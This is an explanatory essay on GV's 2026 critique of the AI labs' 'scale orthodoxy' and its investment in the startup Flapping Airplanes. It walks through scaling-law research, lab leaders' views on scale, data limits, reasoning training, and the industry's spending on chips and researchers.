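# GV's "scale orthodoxy" critique and the investment in Flapping Airplanes

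## GV, Flapping Airplanes and the January 2026 investment

GV, the venture capital firm of Google's parent company Alphabet, published the short essay *Better Wings* in January 2026 to explain why it had invested in Flapping Airplanes, an AI research company in San Francisco that was then about two months old. GV's central claim is that the major AI labs have settled into a "scale orthodoxy", the belief that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) will come from more electrical power, computing and data. GV thinks the next advance needs a different method.

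GV doesn't name any labs, but the strongest general models come chiefly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alphabet owns both GV and Google DeepMind. It is odd for one Alphabet business to tell the public that another's working method has gone stale.

### GV and its investment essays

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, known as limited partners, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Most of those companies return little or nothing, so the firm's profits come from the few whose shares multiply in value. It usually collects those profits only when a company lists on the stock market or is sold.

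GV began in 2009 as Google Ventures, with $60 million, and now manages more than $10 billion and supports 400 companies. Unusually, it has only one limited partner, Alphabet. GV calls itself "non-strategic" and says it invests independently of Alphabet, though it also offers its startups introductions to Google and other Alphabet companies. The Flapping Airplanes deal fits that description fairly well, since a firm that existed to promote Google's research strategy would be unlikely to publish an essay criticizing "scale orthodoxy."

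Still, a firm can choose its companies freely and have a large interest in how they turn out. Alphabet would profit through GV's shares if Flapping Airplanes succeeds and through Google DeepMind if the large labs' method wins, whether or not anyone there planned it that way. GV's own stake in this argument, however, is in Flapping Airplanes, which is challenging that method.

Venture firms routinely publish essays like *Better Wings*. GV's *News Archive* includes one from April 2022 on the firm's investment in Veza, a data-security company, among dozens of interviews and announcements. These essays are a form of advertising, and GV lists communications and marketing among the help it gives its companies. A founder with several funding offers may read them to see how a firm talks about the people it backs. Researchers may read them as job advertisements. *Better Wings* ends with an appeal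 to people who are tired of making small improvements to other companies' models, and *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn's equivalent essay for the venture firm Sequoia Capital, ends with a recruiting email address. The essays also show later investors which firms invested first.

An essay written for those readers would praise the team and criticize its rivals whether or not they deserved it. So although *Better Wings* is a good source for what GV argued, it is weak evidence that GV was right.

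### The founders

Ben Spector, his brother Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded Flapping Airplanes in late 2025. In *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, Stanciuc (2026) counts it among the "neolabs", startups that focus on research before building products. Investors have given several of them very large sums on that basis.

The brothers were 25 and 26 when Cahn wrote about them. Ben, the younger, was at MIT and then did doctoral research at Stanford under the computer scientist Chris Ré. Asher studied at Harvard, became a debating champion and earned a doctorate in statistics at Stanford. Smith spent three years at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, while still a student at Georgia Tech, and held a Thiel fellowship, a grant for young people who want to build something instead of attending classes. *Better Wings* mentions Smith only once, by first name, and GV credits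 the founding to the brothers. None of the investors' essays mentions any of the three having trained a large commercial model. GV treats such inexperience as a merit and praises the company for hiring people whom the labs have "not yet" taught to believe in scale.

The investors knew some of these people well before the company existed. According to Index Ventures' *Taking Flight*, one Index investor had been friendly with Asher since they were students at Harvard, and another met Ben by chance in Ré's office and went for a two-hour walk with him. GV published a piece on Ré's lessons for entrepreneurs in 2020.

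Much of Ben Spector's reputation comes from Prod, a startup incubator. *Ivy League Student Groups Help Members Launch Startups, Court VCs*, an outside account from GovTech, describes Prod as a student-run nonprofit, formed in 2021 for undergraduates at MIT, Harvard and Stanford, and so private that its leaders ignored the reporter's messages. GV calls Spector Prod's founder, while Index says he co-founded and led it.

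Prod's alumni include Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool; Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models; and Etched, which designs chips for running them. GovTech estimated the three companies' combined value at $45 billion. GV also counts Decart, an AI video company, and values the "ecosystem" that Spector helped to start at more than $50 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to Prod. Youssef Rezkalla, a Boston venture capitalist, told GovTech that people think of it as a "holy grail" when it is really a group of ambitious founders with good ties to investors. A programme that admits the most driven students at three elite universities would have an impressive list of graduates even if it taught them nothing. The record does suggest that Spector can spot and recruit talented people, which is valuable for a new lab, but it is much weaker evidence that those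 people can find a better way to train AI.

The company's name plays on the fact that birds flap their wings and airplanes don't, which engineers have long cited as proof that a machine can do what an animal does without copying the animal. A flapping airplane would borrow something from biology. Cahn reads the name as a nod to a more biological idea of machine intelligence. Index also sees it as a sign of readiness to question assumptions. The company says the name "embodies our culture", according to IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes*.

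### The seed round

Flapping Airplanes announced itself and a $180 million seed round on 28 January 2026. A seed round, a startup's first main sale of shares, more often raises a few million. None of the investors' essays gives the company's valuation, but Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), a notice about a former student, and EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026), which credits the news site TechCrunch, both put it at $1.5 billion. If that figure includes the new money, as valuations usually do, the investors together got about 12% of the company.

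The investors were paying for a plan and a team. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Smith and Asher Spector, gives the staff as 11 people, or about $136 million of valuation per person. The company had no product, and its founders had put off looking for business customers because customers would draw effort away from research. Most of the money was to go on computing. That is consistent with betting on something other than scale, since the only way to test a new training method is to train models with it. But the bet was always going to be expensive, and in October 2026 the company raised another $1 billion at four times the January valuation.

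The investors disagree about who led the seed round. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and firms care about the credit. GV writes that it co-led with Sequoia, and that Index and Menlo Ventures took part. Index writes that it co-led with GV and Sequoia. Cahn does not say who led.

According to IQ.wiki, which cites the company's website, Index, GV and Sequoia jointly led the round, and Menlo was among the other investors, alongside XTX Ventures, Conviction and several more. Accounts of who led may differ because the investment came in stages. GV refers to "initial funding rounds", and Sequoia Capital dates its partnership with the company to 2025, before the announcement. Perhaps GV and Sequoia led a first purchase of shares late that year, Index joined as a leader soon afterwards, and the company announced the total as one round. This is a guess that no published account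 of the deal confirms. The evidence better supports the view that the round as announced had three joint leaders.

*Better Wings* is undated, and some accounts place it in February, but GV's *News* page lists it under 28 January 2026. Index published its essay on the same day, so both were announcements timed for the launch. GV was therefore writing before almost all of the large labs' 2026 releases, and before Flapping Airplanes had any results to show.

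### Training, compute and data

GV's complaint concerns how companies make AI models, and a few terms are needed to follow it.

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training means setting those numbers. A computer feeds the model a passage from a body of text called the training data, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The computer then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this trillions of times. Labs call this long first stage pretraining, and follow it with further training that teaches the model to answer questions, solve problems and use tools.

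Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. As a rule of thumb, pretraining a standard model needs about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 6 followed by 24 zeros. Doubling either the model's size or the amount of data doubles the compute. The work runs on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which is why GV's formula includes electrical power alongside compute and data.

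Labs need a way to tell whether the extra spending has bought anything, and the commonest one is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen before. For each token, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes −ln *p*, the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all the tokens:

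loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *N* is the number of tokens.

A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it, and one that gave it a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6. Lower is better. Perfect prediction would score zero, but no real model can achieve that because people's writing is not fully predictable. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Both numbers measure only prediction, so labs have to test separately whether a model with a lower loss is also better at mathematics or programming.

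Flapping Airplanes set out to solve the problem of data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, which is how much ability a model gains from a given amount of training data. The company bases its case on a comparison with people. According to the description in startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a person encounters at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood and is still more capable than today's AI. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company estimates humans are between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models.

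That estimate must rest on more than token counts. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 5,000 times the three billion for a person, a ratio that is only a twentieth of the company's lower figure. The rest must come from a judgement that people achieve much more with their few billion tokens than models do with their trillions, and that judgement is far harder to quantify.

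Data efficiency does not necessarily reduce compute. A model might need less text because it goes over the same text many times or does more work on every sentence, and either would increase the compute needed. In the launch interview, Smith made a similar point about the cost of running a finished model. According to TBPN Digest, Smith suspected that data-efficient models might be larger than today's, since the brain seems to do more computing per token than current models.

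## How scaling became the AI labs' working rule, and who doubted it, 2019 to 2025

The belief in scaling that GV attacks was a minority view in 2019. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, held it. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, he recalled measuring how models improved with scale when a training run cost $1,000 or $10,000. Many people inside and outside OpenAI did not think the trend would lead anywhere. By 2025, he said, the industry was getting to runs that cost up to $10 billion.

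### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), made the best-known argument for scale before anyone had published much data to support it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

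Sutton's evidence is a few cases from the history of AI. Chess researchers spent years building a human understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes all of this to the exponentially falling cost of computing, which means that over any period slightly longer than a typical research project, methods that can use more computing will overtake those that can't.

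Amodei regards this as the labs' own view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, he called Sutton's hypothesis "basically the same" as one he had written down in 2017. The two overlap, but Sutton was writing about which methods researchers should look for. He named search and learning, and did not mention language models. He wanted AI that can "discover like we can" rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered, and a model trained to predict human writing is at least partly the latter. He also didn't suggest that research was over, since somebody had to invent self-play before anybody could scale it. His argument also depends on computing getting cheaper for everyone, not on one company buying ten times as much of it.

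So a company looking for a better general learning method can cite Sutton in its support about as fairly as the large labs can. But Sutton also says that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of trying to build machines that work the way they think their own minds work, and Flapping Airplanes, which draws inspiration from the brain, will have to be careful about that.

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objected that the successful systems were full of human design choices, and that needing billions of examples where a person needs a handful is a sign that something is missing. He also complained that only very large companies could afford the computing. GV's 2026 critique has much in common with his.

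### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) supplied the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The group, nearly all at OpenAI and including Amodei, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss.

The results followed power laws, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a given factor multiplied another by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. When data was plentiful, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. When the researchers chose the best model size for each budget, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. This regularity made the finding commercially important because a lab could now train a few cheap models and extrapolate from the results to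 estimate how an expensive one would perform before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 moved the loss by only a few percent. They were reshaping the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. Their result therefore tells us little about designs that no one had tried, though a reader could easily take it to mean that clever design was a waste of time.

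Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that each further improvement takes more compute than the last, and that the loss has to level off somewhere above zero. Their formulas also contradicted each other when extended far enough. At around 10²⁴ operations, the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They guessed that the laws would break down there or earlier, at a loss of about 1.7, and that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. They thought this point was still many orders of magnitude away, but OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out a few months later with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about a third of that compute. The formula needed replacing when labs reached the predicted breaking point.

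### Chinchilla and the formula

According to the 2020 scaling laws, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Labs followed this advice. By early 2022 the biggest models had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and nearly all had been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a mistake. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the earlier error to the schedule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The adjustments start large and become smaller towards the end, and the small ones produce much of the final improvement. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for every run, so reading off the loss partway through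 made short training look worse than it was and distorted the estimate of how much extra data was worth.

DeepMind tested the new rule on a large scale. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same amount of compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this compares only one pair of models, which also differed in a few small ways, but the gap was large, and Chinchilla took much less compute to run.

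Their formula for the loss has become the standard example of a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because the text itself is unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the data grow. The published values, fitted to experiments, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

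For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion, which gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Now suppose a lab has ten times the compute. Compute is proportional to N times D, so splitting the increase evenly makes each about 3.16 (√10) times larger, or 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. A second tenfold increase lowers the loss to 1.81, and a third to 1.78. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by less.

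If the lab instead has no more text but can make the model as large as it likes, then with N infinite the size penalty vanishes and the data penalty stays the same. The loss is 1.69 + 0.163, or about 1.85. This is barely better than the loss of a model trained with ten times the compute and some new text, so the formula implies that data matters too.

It also describes the kind of progress Flapping Airplanes wants to make. With β at 0.28, halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much text. If a better training method raised β to 0.5 and nothing else changed, halving the penalty would take four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues said in an appendix that future training methods should try to raise these exponents. Their main result was itself a better method. By their formula, a model trained in Chinchilla's proportions would have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter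 of the compute.

The published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, recovered the results of 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the colours of the dots in one of its charts and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind had rounded the exponents too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, which one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed. The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind's other two methods gave 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) also give about 20.

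| Predicted pretraining loss | Constants of 2022 | Constants of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| Infinitely large model, Chinchilla's data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Model of Chinchilla's size, unlimited data | 1.77 | 1.90 |

The correction leaves the general pattern intact but reverses the order of the last two rows. Unlimited text would have helped Chinchilla far more than unlimited size under the 2022 constants, but about the same amount under the 2024 constants. This weakens one reason for thinking that data is the main limit on models, though the exact amount is uncertain because the standard error on the new value of B is more than half of B itself.

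Labs still use the approach, with amendments. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use its model will often train a smaller one on far more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Researchers also keep proposing better formulas. On one large collection of training runs, the law in *Skaling* (2026) predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's law, although it was hardly better at the most distant predictions. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating such curves, still calls the 2022 approach "widely used".

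### Three claims that often pass for one

People who say that scaling works may mean that pretraining loss falls predictably as models and data grow, that models with lower loss are more capable, or that scale alone will produce artificial general intelligence. GV's phrase "scale orthodoxy" refers to the last belief, which has by far the weakest evidence.

The experiments above are good evidence that loss falls predictably. People disagree mainly about the constants and the exact form of the curve.

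In 2020 it was unclear whether lower loss would make a model more capable. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that this would be important to check, and warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Chinchilla's results were encouraging. It had a lower loss than Gopher, and it beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and tied in two. But it did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. A lower average loss therefore does not guarantee improvement on any particular task. Still, the broad link held up well enough in the following years for companies to bet billions of dollars on it.

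No experiment of this kind could show that scale alone is enough for general intelligence. A lab can use a curve fitted to loss to estimate how well a future model will predict text, and perhaps roughly how it will score on tests like those used on earlier models, but not to determine whether a model with a loss of 1.75 could run a company or plan its own research.

### What the lab leaders claimed

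If there is an orthodoxy, the heads of the large labs ought to profess it. They don't all profess the same thing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a September 2024 blog post, *The Intelligence Age*, that deep learning "got predictably better with scale". He went further in a February 2025 post, *Three Observations*, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", chiefly compute and data. He added that one could apparently spend any amount of money and get predictable gains, and that scaling laws accurately predict this.

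The scaling laws above describe loss, so they do not predict that intelligence will grow with the logarithm of resources, as Altman claimed. Under his claim, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, whereas in Hoffmann's formula each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the last. Altman may still be right, since small reductions in an already low loss might be worth a lot, but his claim needs separate evidence. He justified the spending with another observation, that the economic value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself. He also wrote that the technical road to general intelligence "looks fairly clear".

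Even so, Altman (2025) gave ideas a lot of credit. In June he wrote that the scientific insights behind OpenAI's models were "hard-won". In September he praised OpenAI researchers Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor for scaling up reinforcement learning when conventional wisdom held that it didn't scale.

Amodei comes closest to the position GV describes. His 2017 document "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" holds that clever techniques don't matter very much and that only a few things do. He listed seven: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. He told Patel in early 2026 that he still believed the hypothesis, and he gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

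But Amodei also attributes progress to better algorithms. At the CFR event he estimated that they cut the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence fourfold each year, while training spending rose about tenfold. If both figures are right, the labs' effective resources were growing 40-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale more than a third of that growth came from better algorithms. So improving algorithms is a large part of what Anthropic does, even if Amodei thinks no single trick is decisive.

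Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said repeatedly in the weeks before GV's essay that scale would probably not be enough. In December 2025 he told an audience in San Francisco that the industry must push the scaling of current systems "to the maximum" and that it "could be the entirety" of a generally intelligent system, according to Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI scaling 'must be pushed to the maximum'*. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports that at the same event he guessed general intelligence would need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the Transformer, on top of scaling.

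Later that month, he said on Google DeepMind's podcast that about half of the lab's effort went to scaling and half to innovation, and that he was betting both would be needed, according to Versolexis' transcript, *The Future of Intelligence*. He also told the newsletter Big Technology that his only question was whether large models are a key component of general intelligence or the only component. By May 2026, he was more confident that the industry was on the right technical path, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

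So "orthodoxy" is a poor description of the stated views of Alphabet's own lab, a fair but incomplete description of Anthropic's, and somewhere in between for OpenAI's. But a lab can say it needs new ideas and still spend nearly all its money on data centres. Hassabis described an even split of effort, but he didn't break down the budget.

### The supply of text

The amount of data the formula requires poses a practical problem. By Hoffmann and colleagues' main estimate, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion.

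In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the useful stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. They projected that if trends continued, labs would be training on all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained small models on extra text. In 2022, the same group had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They changed to a later date partly because carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and other edited text, and partly because models can learn from training on the same passage several times.

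That revision is a reason to treat the date as approximate, but the underlying argument is hard to dispute, because labs can buy more chips but not another internet's worth of text. The estimate leaves out private messages, video and model-generated text, all of which labs could use to some extent. It also assumes that models will keep learning as inefficiently as they do now, and a lab that got more from each token would run out of data later.

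Few people had done more to make scaling respectable than Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In December 2024, he told the audience at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, that pretraining as they knew it would "unquestionably end" because compute was growing and data was not. "We have but one internet," he said, and compared data to a fossil fuel.

### The doubters of 2025

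Running out of text would only make scaling harder, but in 2025 several prominent researchers argued that scaling itself was the wrong idea, or at least an incomplete one.

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, so that a model can excel in a difficult test and then make a silly mistake in ordinary work. His argument is quite close to GV's and appeared two months earlier. Sutskever also had an interest in it, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion on the promise of a different approach.

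Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is cited in defence of language models, was also a sceptic. In a conversation with Patel in September 2025, he argued that such models learn to imitate what people say but don't learn from experience what happens when they act. He said they have no goal in the world and so get no feedback when they are wrong. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which he thought would be another case of the bitter lesson. Patel later put the objection to Amodei, noting that Sutton might phrase it differently. He said that anything with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use Excel.

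Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, was more moderate. He told Patel in October 2025 that general intelligence was about a decade away, and he expected that data, hardware and algorithms would all have to improve together. He sharply criticized reinforcement learning, the labs' newest success. A model may write out a long solution and receive a single mark at the end, right or wrong, and training then reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the bad ones. He compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. But he thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and he did not advocate abandoning large models.

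In April 2025, Yann LeCun said that "most interesting problems scale extremely badly," according to Business Insider. That November, he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company. It was to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

A survey suggests that the doubts of these four famous critics were common in the field. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published it in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence.

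If three quarters of the researchers who answered the survey rejected the belief in scaling, it was an orthodoxy only inside a few companies. But the survey has weaknesses. Most respondents were academics, who cannot afford to train large models and may resent a theory in which only large models matter. People who don't build frontier systems may also be slow to notice what those systems can do. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, because approaches were changing during the survey.

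### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Labs had changed how they used their compute. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts reached the correct answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful chains of reasoning more likely.

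OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved an average of 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI also published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both in reinforcement learning and in answering each question. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar result in more detail. Reinforcement learning, with no human-written solutions to imitate, raised one of its models' scores on the same exam from 16% to 71%.

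This partly answers the argument that training text is running out. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers makes its own training material, and a lab can use more compute to give it more practice. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks besides mathematics contests, and that pretraining was also still producing gains. On this view, the critics were wrong to conclude from a shortage of text that scaling was exhausted.

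The new method did not make models learn more from each example, and if anything it used a great deal of practice. When Patel raised this, Amodei accepted that there was a real puzzle, since models read trillions of tokens and people don't, but he guessed that it probably wouldn't matter. A model starts from random numbers, while a human baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so training may have to do some of what evolution did as well as what happens as a child grows up. Once trained, a model can learn a great deal from the material it is given. This analogy is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the inefficiency is unavoidable.

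Training models to reason began as a new research idea and then became another use for compute. In the post praising Pachocki and Sidor, Altman named "Ilya", evidently Sutskever, among the people behind the first ideas. Reasoning training, the largest advance of 2024 and 2025, therefore supports both Sutskever's view that research matters and Amodei's view that simple methods improve with scale. It doesn't make clear whether the next advance will need another idea of the same size.

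When GV's essay appeared, outsiders couldn't settle the matter from published data because, as Patel pointed out, no one had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like those for pretraining. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Amodei's one remaining doubt, on long timescales, was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thought models were already carrying over skills from checkable tasks to these, and he was "almost certain" that the labs had a reliable path.

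## The competition for chips and researchers, and the licence deals, 2023 to January 2026

GV blames the belief in scaling for turning research into an arms race and startups into "licensing vehicles", changes it thought were already under way by January 2026. There is plenty of evidence of a race, although much of it concerns business more than research. The claim about startups is harder to judge because GV does not define "licensing vehicle" or give an example.

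### Spending on chips and data centres

Alphabet reported that its capital spending, most of it on servers and data centres, rose from $32 billion in 2023 to about $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Meta's rose from $28 billion to $39 billion and then $72 billion over the same years. Nvidia supplied most of the specialised AI chips. Its data-centre revenue was $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023. Three years later it was $193.7 billion, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

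Heavy spending is an arms race only if companies spend partly because their rivals do, and the companies' leaders have more or less said that they do. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

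But capital spending is a poor measure of research, because the same data centres also run search engines, advertising, cloud services and chatbots. A company that no longer believed in scaling would still need many chips to serve its existing models to hundreds of millions of people.

The size of the largest training runs is a better measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 25 times as much in 28 months, or about fourfold growth a year. But Epoch AI found that training compute had been growing four- or fivefold a year since 2010, long before most researchers believed in scaling. The belief therefore did not start the trend, though it may have kept it going once each step cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

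A big training run can also be closer to manufacturing than to research, since the lab may be following a recipe it has already worked out. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 went on research and development, and that only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. This suggests that OpenAI didn't think scale was all it needed, but many of the experiments may have been about how to scale, so the figures don't show how much effort went into different methods.

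The race makes it harder for a newcomer to test an idea at the scale the large labs care about. In a quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) disclosed that it had committed $30 billion to renting cloud computing over several years, mainly for its own research and development. That is more than 160 times Flapping Airplanes' seed round, even though Nvidia's main business is selling chips.

### The price of researchers

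In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in senior roles had received offers that large and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus. That month Meta also agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI lab. The New York Times later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted an offer from Meta of about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much.

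These are the extreme cases, and some of the figures come from rivals or unnamed sources. They still count against GV's account, because a company that believed intelligence was only a matter of power, compute and data would have no reason to pay one researcher $250 million. A likelier explanation is that scale makes good researchers more valuable. If a company spends $10 billion on training, a researcher who makes it 5% more efficient saves $500 million. The same idea would save far less money at a university with a few hundred chips.

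The competition for chips intensifies the competition for researchers. Sequoia Capital praises Flapping Airplanes for avoiding the trend of hiring "brand name" AI talent at any price. But the company's investors were paying mainly for its team, and they probably would not have valued it so highly if researchers had been cheap to hire.

### Fewer published methods

The decline in publication is better evidence of damage to research. Google researchers published the Transformer architecture in 2017, and the scaling-law papers of 2020 and 2022 contained enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes in them. In March 2023 OpenAI released a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training compute, data make-up and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish and was holding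 back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria changed between the two years, so the fall is only a rough guide to how much disclosure declined. There are also exceptions, such as DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model.

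The belief in scale is probably not to blame for this. Labs keep methods secret because the methods are worth money. A method that needs a billion-dollar data centre is partly protected by its cost, but anyone could copy one that worked with little data and modest compute. If Flapping Airplanes finds such a method, it will have a stronger reason for secrecy than OpenAI had in 2023.

### Two readings of "licensing vehicles"

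GV may mean startups that build their products on a large lab's model. They pay for each use of the model and add their own software. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of specialised data. The phrase "merely fine-tuning the giants" in GV's closing appeal supports this reading.

These startups are exposed because their suppliers are often also their competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut access to its Claude models for Windsurf, an AI programming tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. But even if these startups are licensing vehicles, they can be very good businesses, as GV knows. Cursor, which GV cites as evidence of Ben Spector's eye for talent, grew by offering other companies' models inside a programming tool and only later trained substantial models of its own. In 2024 GV led a funding round for Harvey, whose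 assistant for lawyers ran on OpenAI's models.

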